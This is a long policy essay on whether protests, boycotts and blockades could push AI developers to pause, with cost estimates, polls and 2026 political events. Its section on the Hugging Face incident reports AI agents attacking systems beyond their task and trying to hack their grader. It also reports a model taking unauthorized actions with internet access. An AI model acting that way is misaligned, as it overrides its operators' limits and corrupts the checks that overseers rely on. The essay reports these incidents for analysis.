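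In King's model, a boycott threatens a company's reputation as well as its sales, and does so indirectly, through media coverage. A company that has recently lost sales or reputation is easier to influence. His data on US boycotts supported the model. Media coverage made companies more likely to concede, especially those whose reputation had already declined.

King (2011) distinguishes market disruption, which makes it harder for a company to gain and use resources, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties such as the media. AI safety protests cause almost no market disruption. Any direct influence they have on companies probably comes through news coverage.

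King's sample contains only boycotts reported in major national newspapers, so it is weak evidence of how often obscure ones succeed. He has also wondered whether the effect is wearing off. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many boycotts competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out".

Despite its name, the model leaves out governments, but boycotts also change how politicians treat a company. In the US, politicians refund a larger share of a boycotted company's campaign contributions, Congress invites it to fewer hearings, and the company wins fewer government contracts. Protest can therefore weaken a company's influence over the rules it must follow, even if its sales don't fall.

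### PauseAI UK and Parliament

PauseAI UK has the best-documented record of working with legislators, although it wrote the account itself while seeking donors. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis in which 63 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. TIME had established that the company did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

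A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter and the embarrassment of the TIME story may both have helped, or Google may have planned to do it anyway. Early access is one of the smaller concessions demanded, and developers can easily withhold it. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the same institute, according to Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

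In October 2025 PauseAI UK showed MPs and peers a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed. The film's director, Michaël Trazzi, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind the month before. In December the group helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. MPs don't have to name the person who wrote their speech, so a search of the parliamentary record for "PauseAI" would probably understate the group's influence.

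The debate could not change the law. PauseAI UK has also submitted evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and wants it amended so that the AI Security Institute is told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It is campaigning for a law on liability for harm caused by AI. The amendment would cost developers very little and a strict liability law could cost them much more, but neither would directly limit training.

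The group also has contacts in Brussels. Brando Benifei, one of the EU AI Act's main authors, spoke at the group's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026. He argued that the Act's code of practice could extend to how companies use models internally. This matters for a slowdown because developers increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

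In the US, both sides of the AI regulation debate spent far more on elections than the protest groups have ever had. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits by late September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

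Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million.

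Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Public First Action, the network's central non-profit, had raised more than $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic ruled out spending its gift on elections. Amodei himself gave the network another $1 million.

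Stan reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. If Leading the Future started with $100 million and received nothing more, it spent about $80 million, so a good part of that must have gone to something other than congressional races.

The table shows six races in which one or both sides spent money. The figures come from Stan and from Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means no reported spending.

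| Race | Money from Leading the Future | Money from groups wanting stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1m to $4.8m for Darline Graham | — | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.51m for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $0.61m against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
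| Colorado 8th | — | $0.6m against Gabe Evans, $0.98m for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Alabama 2nd | — | $0.96m for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | — | $0.26m for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won the general election |

Neither side gained much from its spending. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost even though outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't mean voters rejected the issue. The money Leading the Future spent against Bores would have funded the central, British and American PauseAI groups for more than eleven years.

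After that primary, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public anger about AI was more effective than money in the 2026 midterms. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says this anger helped Democrats win control of Congress.

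A legislator who won by attacking data centres now has a reason to vote for some kind of AI regulation, but that regulation may well concern electricity bills, since voters complained about those. Safety groups would still have to persuade the new Congress to limit AI training too.

### Anthropic's June proposal

In a post in early June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. According to Quartz (2026), the post was by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, which was already partly under way because Claude wrote most of the company's new code.

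Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, for much the same reason it had given in February. A joint pause would need rules on what would start and end it, and someone to oversee it. Neither existed. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that nobody else had agreed to a pause.

OpenAI made a more modest request the same week. It asked Congress for a federal framework that would require government testing of the most capable models and support monitoring of progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). Testing and monitoring could show when a slowdown was needed, but would not cause one.

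Some outsiders doubted Anthropic's sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argued that the company was right to warn people and had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

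### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pauses

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer were working as a swarm of agents, programs that take actions on their own. Amodei writes in his September essay that they attacked targets unrelated to the task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work.

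The likely cause was reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can learn to earn the reward by cheating, for example by changing its score instead of doing the task. Nolan reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were seeking a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

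Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It also introduced monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

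Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 1 September. After three incidents with its models, it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that most of the training had resumed by 1 September. Some high-risk training remained on hold until staff had reviewed it or updated the monitoring tools.

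In one of the incidents, a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. In another, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. The company spends an average of $1.2 million a year per employee, so 150 people cost $15 million a month. If all 150 had moved in April, when the transfers began, the company would have redirected about $75 million of work by the end of August, which is equal to ten hours of its revenue.

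### Amodei's September plan

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

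He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The second step depends on rivals, and parts of it also depend on government help with competition law. The third step depends on China as well.

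Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, supported the proposal. Hassabis said "the direction is correct", though he thought parts of the plan needed another look. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down, according to Lexie White.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. In his newsletter article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Karpf also disputed Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Bank supervisors can rely on government penalties, whereas an evaluator can do little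 if the company ignores its advice.

### What the US government did

The government's measures in 2026 were mostly voluntary. In June President Trump gave officials until 1 August to prepare a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

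The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came later, and Amodei writes that it advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments during an accident and might build some trust, but it doesn't limit which AI models anyone trains.

### The November delay and the 14-day wait

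In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five parts. It would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself and how quickly the frontier as a whole could advance. Amodei also announced two measures that Anthropic would take without waiting for the law.

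Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

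A six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion in sales, according to the earlier estimate for a late release. The loss could be smaller, because the company might make up some of the time before release.

The other measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to help build its successors. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

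**W × (1 − 1/s)**

days. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait costs 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.3 days of progress. METR, the company's outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if a single new model accounted for all of that speedup, the wait would cost less than seven days.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay progress by 10 to 15 days given the 20% speedup. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, has adopted a wait about a fifth as long, although he says it may grow longer.

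The table shows how far each proposal had got by early December.

| Measure | Status | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Summer training pauses | Mostly over | — |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | A law, if other developers refuse |
| Six-week training delay | Under way at Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement in January |
| 14-day wait | Adopted by Anthropic | Anthropic's willingness to keep it |
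| Common limits on the pace of progress | Proposed | Rivals and the US government |
| International limits | Proposed | The US, China and others |

None of this is the pause that protesters want. Amodei still rejects one, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position is compatible with the June proposal for the option of a temporary pause if that pause is an emergency measure that Anthropic hopes never to use. PauseAI thinks that an emergency justifying a pause has already begun.

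### What activists made of it

The September plan evidently did not satisfy protesters. Two months after it appeared, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic, some calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's speed limit would slow but not ban.

Campaigners who work on policy responded more favourably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent accidents. Lifland, who favours pausing as soon as possible, thinks Amodei's approach would gain too little time.

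### Did protest contribute?

Protest probably had little effect on the timing of the developers' moves. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, but Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" then, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones of the time. He says he changed his mind because the models had changed. The summer pauses followed specific accidents and applied to the kinds of training and testing involved in them. Anthropic began moving engineers to security work in April, before both the accidents and the workers' petition.

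The costs are also evidence against protest as the main cause. A half-day blockade costs Anthropic at most about $4 million, so the six-week delay cost as much as 100 to 280 blockades. QuitGPT's boycott of OpenAI sent customers to Anthropic. If managers had only been comparing the cost of disruption with the cost of conceding, they would have ignored the protesters and started training in November.

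Similar demands are also weak evidence that protesters influenced developers, because both groups could have reached them separately from the same arguments about AI. In March, Stop the AI Race marched to demand that each developer promise to pause if the others did, and in June Anthropic asked for a coordinated way to pause. But Amodei had worked on AI risk since 2016, seven years before PauseAI existed, and Anthropic's first safety policy included a promise to pause.

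Reputation and politics both give reasons to think the protests had some influence. King's model predicts that a campaign will have more effect on a company whose reputation has just fallen, as OpenAI's had after the Hugging Face incident. Polls and the midterms gave developers further reason to appear careful. Layoffs and data centres probably shaped public opinion more than protesters did, but protesters had spent three years presenting the idea of a pause to journalists and politicians, who could then ask chief executives about it.

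Protest could also work through the process by which Amodei thinks companies improve, a "race to the top" in which developers copy one another's safety practices because job candidates, customers and the media reward them. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. If protest makes more engineers care about safety, it increases that reward, even if none of them joins a march.

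## How far protest would have to escalate

Protesters would have to block Anthropic's offices for half a day about 6,000 times to cost it as much as a three-month pause would, even on the highest estimate of what a blockade costs. Alternatively, 120 million people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions for a year. Admitting outside evaluators would cost Anthropic much less, so about 13 of those blockades or 245,000 cancellations would match it.

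### The break-even table

The table measures everything in profit. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to serve its customers, so a cancelled $20 monthly subscription, which would bring in $240 of sales over a year, costs it $204. For data centres, the table counts only the AI developer's loss because the builder usually bears the rest. In the middle case, the developer loses $200 million for each month that a gigawatt of capacity is delayed.

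If Anthropic alone paused for three months, it would lose about $28 billion in sales, or $24 billion in profit, over a year. This estimate assumes that its sales would otherwise have grown 30% a quarter, that half of that growth would have continued without new models, and that it would permanently lose a tenth of its business.

| Demand | Cost to Anthropic in profit | Half-day blockades | Subscriptions cancelled for a year | Gigawatt-months of delay |
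|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators for a year | $0.05bn | 13 to 1,000 | 245,000 | 0.25 |
| Release one model a month late | $0.5bn | 125 to 10,000 | 2.5 million | 2.5 |
| Pause alone for three months | $24bn | 6,000 to 480,000 | 120 million | 120 |
| Grow 30% a quarter instead of 47%, for a year | $48bn | 12,000 to 970,000 | 240 million | 240 |

The last row is the example of pacing used earlier, in which Anthropic loses $57 billion in sales. In subscriptions, that is

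**$57 billion ÷ ($20 × 12) = 237.5 million**

or nearly five times as many subscribers as OpenAI had early in 2026. Anthropic's individual customers bring in only about $13.6 billion a year, so if every one of them left, the company would lose less than a quarter of $57 billion.

Comparing lost profit instead of lost sales gives the same answer if each dollar of lost sales costs the company 85 cents of profit in both a slowdown and a boycott ($48 billion ÷ $204 is again about 240 million). But a company that slows down might also be able to postpone research, hiring and other spending, which it could not do in a boycott. If slower growth cost Anthropic only 15 cents of profit per dollar of lost sales, it would lose about $8.6 billion in profit, the same as from 42 million cancellations.

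The next table changes one assumption at a time for the three-month pause.

| Assumption | Range | Cancellations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the next year, if all of it depends on new models | Fading to almost nothing, or 47% a quarter | 50 million to 310 million |
| Profit lost per dollar of sales during the pause | 15 or 85 cents | 21 million to 120 million |
| Business that leaves for a rival | None, or a tenth | 67 million to 120 million |
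| How long boycotters would otherwise have stayed | Half the year on average, or all of it | 120 million to 235 million |

How far protest would have to escalate depends most on growth, and almost as much on profit per dollar. For blockades, the share of staff who cannot work elsewhere matters even more, because it changes the number needed tenfold.

All these figures also assume that managers expect the campaign to last. If managers think a boycott has a 50% chance of lasting the year, it needs twice as many people to have the same effect on their decision.

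The break-even point also rises as the company grows. If Anthropic kept growing as fast as it did in the third quarter, a protest movement would have to double every five or six months just to keep pace.

Only data centre opponents have come close to the larger figures. Delaying ten gigawatts for a year, or 120 gigawatt-months, would match the three-month pause. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 total about 2.6 gigawatts, or 16 gigawatt-months if each lost half a year. If half of the 12 gigawatts waiting in New York were real projects, the state's year-long moratorium could add 72 gigawatt-months. But several developers would share those losses, whereas the $24 billion is for Anthropic alone.

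### Who might join

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said "too quickly" at 63% in February. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, but opinion seems to have barely changed during a summer of accidents and warnings. Most of the people the movement could persuade apparently already agreed with it.

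Public opinion on a pause is harder to interpret. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 36% favoured it strongly. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed a pause and that it would last until stronger regulations were in place, which probably raised support. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, but the institute campaigns for such a pause.

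CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll with no campaign behind it, found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Earlier in the summer, YouGov (2026) found that most did not see AI as an existential threat. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast are probably thinking about jobs. In a March Ipsos poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% wanted AI development to slow down and almost 75% wanted the government to act to prevent job losses.

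Opponents of data centres have their own pool of potential supporters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, including the 31% of Americans who strongly oppose them. That is well below the 70% in Gallup's survey, perhaps because 30% of Annenberg's respondents were neutral.

Very few of these people protest. A separate survey by YouGov (2026) found that 10% of US adults had attended a protest on any subject in the past year. If people who think AI is developing too fast are as likely to protest as anyone else, about 17 million Americans hold that view and have recently attended a protest. On 17 September, within days of warnings about superintelligence from AI companies' chief executives, about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside a big technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside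 Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

Germany has a similar gap. In September, the local newspaper Walsroder Zeitung asked in the headline of *PauseAI* (2026) why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets. Six weeks later, about 90 people attended a rally at the Brandenburg Gate, according to the organisers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). That is about six people for each of the group's 15 local branches.

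A gap of this kind between sympathy and turnout is normal. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema followed residents of a Dutch town before a 1983 demonstration against nuclear missiles, one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history. About three-quarters sympathised with the demonstrators, one in ten intended to go, and 4% went. Some sympathisers stayed away because nobody asked them to come, and more because they did not care enough to give up a day. Over half of those who intended to go did not, because something got in the way.

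Boycotts require less of participants than sit-ins or blockades do. YouGov found that 27% of Americans had boycotted a product at some point, compared with 3% who had taken part in a sit-in and 2% who had blocked traffic. A campaign that needs many participants will probably recruit them more easily for a customer boycott than for a protest at an office.

### If protest grew tenfold

The best evidence of growth so far comes from London, where about 1,000 people marched on 21 November 2026 to demand a pause, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a Venezuelan news report by CiudadCCS. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure and credits PauseAI with the turnout. The figure may come from the organisers. It is more than three times the peak of the February march, which implies a doubling time of about five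 months. If only half of February's marchers came with PauseAI, the group's own crowd doubled about every three months.

Mills reports that two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion (a climate group known for civil disobedience) and Pull the Plug led hundreds more through central London. Their demands included a halt to the expansion of data centres. PauseAI can therefore now draw a large crowd without its February partner, and perhaps a larger one than that partner can.

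At the slower of the two doubling times, a London march would draw 10,000 people in about 17 months. PauseAI would also need many more supporters. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch in the days before 18 September. If 30,000 did, and the November marchers all came from among them, one in 30 marched. At that rate, a march of 10,000 would require 300,000 sign-ups. The branch's first protest, in 2023, had two people, so its protests have grown more than tenfold before, but from a much smaller base.

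Extinction Rebellion is a precedent. About 1,500 people came to its launch in London in October 2018. Less than three weeks later, several thousand blocked five bridges, and in April 2019 police arrested more than 1,100 people during about eleven days of protest. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June the government legislated for net zero emissions by 2050, though Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. School strikes and a report from the government's own climate advisers also contributed, so the group can claim only part of the credit.

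A crowd ten times as large would not cost a company ten times as much, because extra people cannot block a door that is already blocked. But protesters could come back more often. If each blockade led to four arrests, as on 19 November, blockades on all 250 working days of a year would lead to 1,000 arrests, fewer than Extinction Rebellion had in one month. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much as it costs to admit evaluators if each blockade cost $200,000, four times the low estimate and a twentieth of the high one.

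Tenfold growth could therefore make a small concession cheaper for a developer than enduring the protests. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company, so a campaign would do better to seek this concession from a developer that has not agreed to it. Tenfold growth would still not be nearly enough to force a pause, since even at the highest estimate, 250 blockades would cost Anthropic only about 4% as much as a unilateral pause.

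### If protest matched the largest recent movements

Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump counted nearly 7 million people at more than 2,700 events across the US on 18 October 2025. Organisers of the September 2019 climate strikes counted more than 6 million people worldwide over a week.

An AI movement could probably reach that size only by drawing on the members of existing organisations. Irreplaceable has started to try this. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the October protest, including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Judging by the two dozen people KQED found outside OpenAI, the partners did not bring many of their members. A union might do more if it believed that AI threatened its members' jobs within a year or two and made the issue part of a strike or contract negotiation instead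 of a separate protest.

Even 7 million protesters would cost AI developers little by cancelling their subscriptions. Only about 2.9% of US consumers pay for a major AI service, so the protesters would probably hold about 200,000 subscriptions. If they cancelled all of them for a year, developers would lose a combined $41 million, which is less than one company would spend on evaluators. If protesters were five times as likely as other Americans to subscribe, the loss would be about $200 million. If all 7 million subscribed, it would be $1.4 billion, or 6% of what Anthropic would lose if it paused alone.

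A movement of this size would matter because its members vote. But the climate strikes are again a warning. Governments responded to them with targets and subsidies, but the world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than in 2019. Politicians found it much easier to promise slow change than to stop companies from selling their main product.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite 3.5% of a country's population as the turnout at which protest is supposed to succeed. The figure comes from data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled and published in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5% of the population took part in it at its peak. That would be about 12 million people in the US and 2.4 million in Britain. The British figure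 is 2,400 times the number who marched in London in November.

Chenoweth qualified the rule in a 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which acknowledges two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. The paper describes the rule as a rule of thumb based on past campaigns. Few campaigns have been that large, crowd estimates are rough, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. Organisers who aim for the number might also reach it without the conditions that usually accompanied it, such as wide support among people who did not take part.

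According to the encyclopaedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the data set behind the rule leaves out nonviolent uprisings that failed and violent revolutions that succeeded, and that some uprisings classed as nonviolent involved sticks, stones and burning cars. Leaving out failed nonviolent uprisings would make nonviolence look more effective than it is, but it would undermine the 3.5% rule itself only if some of those uprisings were very large. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have expanded the data set and corrected errors in several later versions.

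Even if the 3.5% rule holds for governments, it provides little evidence about companies. Nearly all the campaigns it is based on wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. A government falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying it, and many of them will see their own relatives in a crowd of 3.5% of the population. A company depends on customers, staff, investors and computing power rather than public obedience, and most people in a large crowd provide none of these.

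The effect of 3.5% participation on a company would depend on who took part. If Anthropic lost customers who provide 3.5% of its revenue, sales growth of 47% a quarter would replace that revenue in under nine days. But 3.5% of its staff is about 186 people, and if they included most of those who know how to train the next model, their departure could delay it by months.

The rule does not fit a campaign for a law very well either. PauseAI wants governments to regulate an industry, which they routinely do without millions of people protesting. A treaty that binds the US and China would be harder to achieve than most regulation, but a much smaller change than a revolution. The share of the population that would need to protest could be far below 3.5%, but studies of revolutions cannot show how far.

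### If there were a serious accident

An accident could make protest grow much faster than either of the other paths could. It would have to do visible harm, for example by shutting down hospitals or a power grid, and people would have to blame the developers instead of a foreign hacker or a careless customer. Campaigners would also need an organisation ready to tell newly frightened people where to go. PauseAI's leaders think a movement can use such a moment only if it already exists.

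The closest precedent is probably Germany after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which began in Japan on 11 March 2011. The next day about 60,000 Germans formed a human chain between Stuttgart and a nuclear power station, in a protest organisers had planned long before the disaster. Within days Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down temporarily. More than 200,000 people marched on 26 March, and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022.

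But Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been organising since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, which Merkel's had weakened only months before. AI campaigners have neither a movement that old nor a similar law to build on. The state, rather than the cost of protest, made the reactors' owners close them, and in 2021 it agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

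The evidence from the United States is more mixed. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington in May, and about 200,000 attended a rally in New York that September. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, but they had been cancelling orders since before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity.

An accident would also make it cheaper for a company to give in. Suppose managers think there is an 80% chance that the government will order everyone to pause anyway. Pausing first then costs the company extra only in the remaining 20% of cases, so the expected cost falls from $24 billion to $4.8 billion. That would still equal the loss from 24 million cancelled subscriptions, but frightened customers, insurers and courts could add pressure that a boycott cannot.

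September 2026 was a mild test of this scenario. News of rogue AI agents and Jacob Coxon's warning brought PauseAI UK its rush of supporters, and its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot, "Suddenly the message clicks." Crowds were still small that week, and the march of 1,000 came two months later, perhaps because it takes that long to organise new supporters into a march. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had finished most of their summer pauses. After an accident, companies and governments may make their main decisions before protesters have organised anything, so groups that want to influence those decisions would need to prepare their demands in advance.

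### Disruption and public support

A movement can lose support by escalating. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments in which people read about more or less extreme protests. The causes included animal rights and opposition to Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking roads and vandalising property. In all six, people supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. This was largely true even of people who already agreed with the cause.

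Disruption might still help other groups in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed more reasonable. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

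There is also evidence from a real protest. Markus Ostarek and three colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and something else that month could have contributed to it.

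By this reasoning, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look moderate. But people in the experiments knew which group had done what. A voter who half-remembers a news report may not distinguish between PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, and so could blame PauseAI for a blockade that its rules forbid.

People also find some tactics much more acceptable than others. In the YouGov survey about protest, 82% of Americans called marches always or usually acceptable, while 81% said the same of boycotts and 67% of sit-ins. Only 18% accepted protesters locking themselves to structures, and 12% accepted blocking traffic. Sitting in Anthropic's doorway is probably closest to a sit-in. Chaining an office door shut, as members of Stop AI have done, is probably less acceptable to most people.

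Some scholars think that movements worry too much about popularity. *What the climate movement gets wrong about disruption* (2024) summarises an argument by Kevin Young, a historian, and Laura Thomas-Walters, an environmental social scientist, about the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. They argue that a boycott hurt downtown businesses until their owners pushed for an end to segregation, even though public opinion was not on the protesters' side. This differs from the usual account, in which peaceful protesters won over white liberals in the North, who pressed President Kennedy to act. Young and Thomas-Walters want climate activists to put similar economic pressure on banks that fund fossil fuels and on pension funds that invest in them.

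Birmingham's shops depended on black customers who could stop buying. The break-even table suggests that AI safety campaigners have no comparable consumer leverage over Anthropic. If their best chance of a pause is to persuade voters and legislators, they need public support more than the Birmingham campaign did. Business customers, lenders and suppliers might be better targets for economic pressure, as Young and Thomas-Walters would suggest, but campaigners would have to find some with their own reasons to listen.

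### Injunctions, prison and fatigue

Courts can greatly increase the penalties for repeated blockades. The people arrested at Anthropic in November were released with tickets. If the company obtained an injunction, a court order forbidding people to block its doors, anyone who blocked them again could be held in contempt of court and might go to jail.

Britain's road protests show how quickly disruptive protest can lead to prison. Insulate Britain began blocking motorways in September 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The government agency that runs the roads obtained injunctions, and by November a judge had sent nine members to prison for between three and six months. In July 2024 another judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years for planning a protest on the M25, the motorway around London. Prosecutors put the economic damage from that protest at about £765,000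 and the cost to the police at more than £1.1 million. An appeal court later shortened the sentences, but they were still long enough that most people would lose their job and perhaps their home.

Prosecution sometimes helps a movement, because a trial draws attention and an unusually harsh sentence can win sympathy, but this depends on the movement being able to replace the people in prison. If Stop AI has 30 members willing to risk arrest (a guess) and each can be arrested three times before a court stops them, the group could sustain 90 arrests, or about 22 blockades at four arrests each. The total cost to Anthropic would exceed the cost of outside evaluators only if each blockade cost the company more than $2.3 million.

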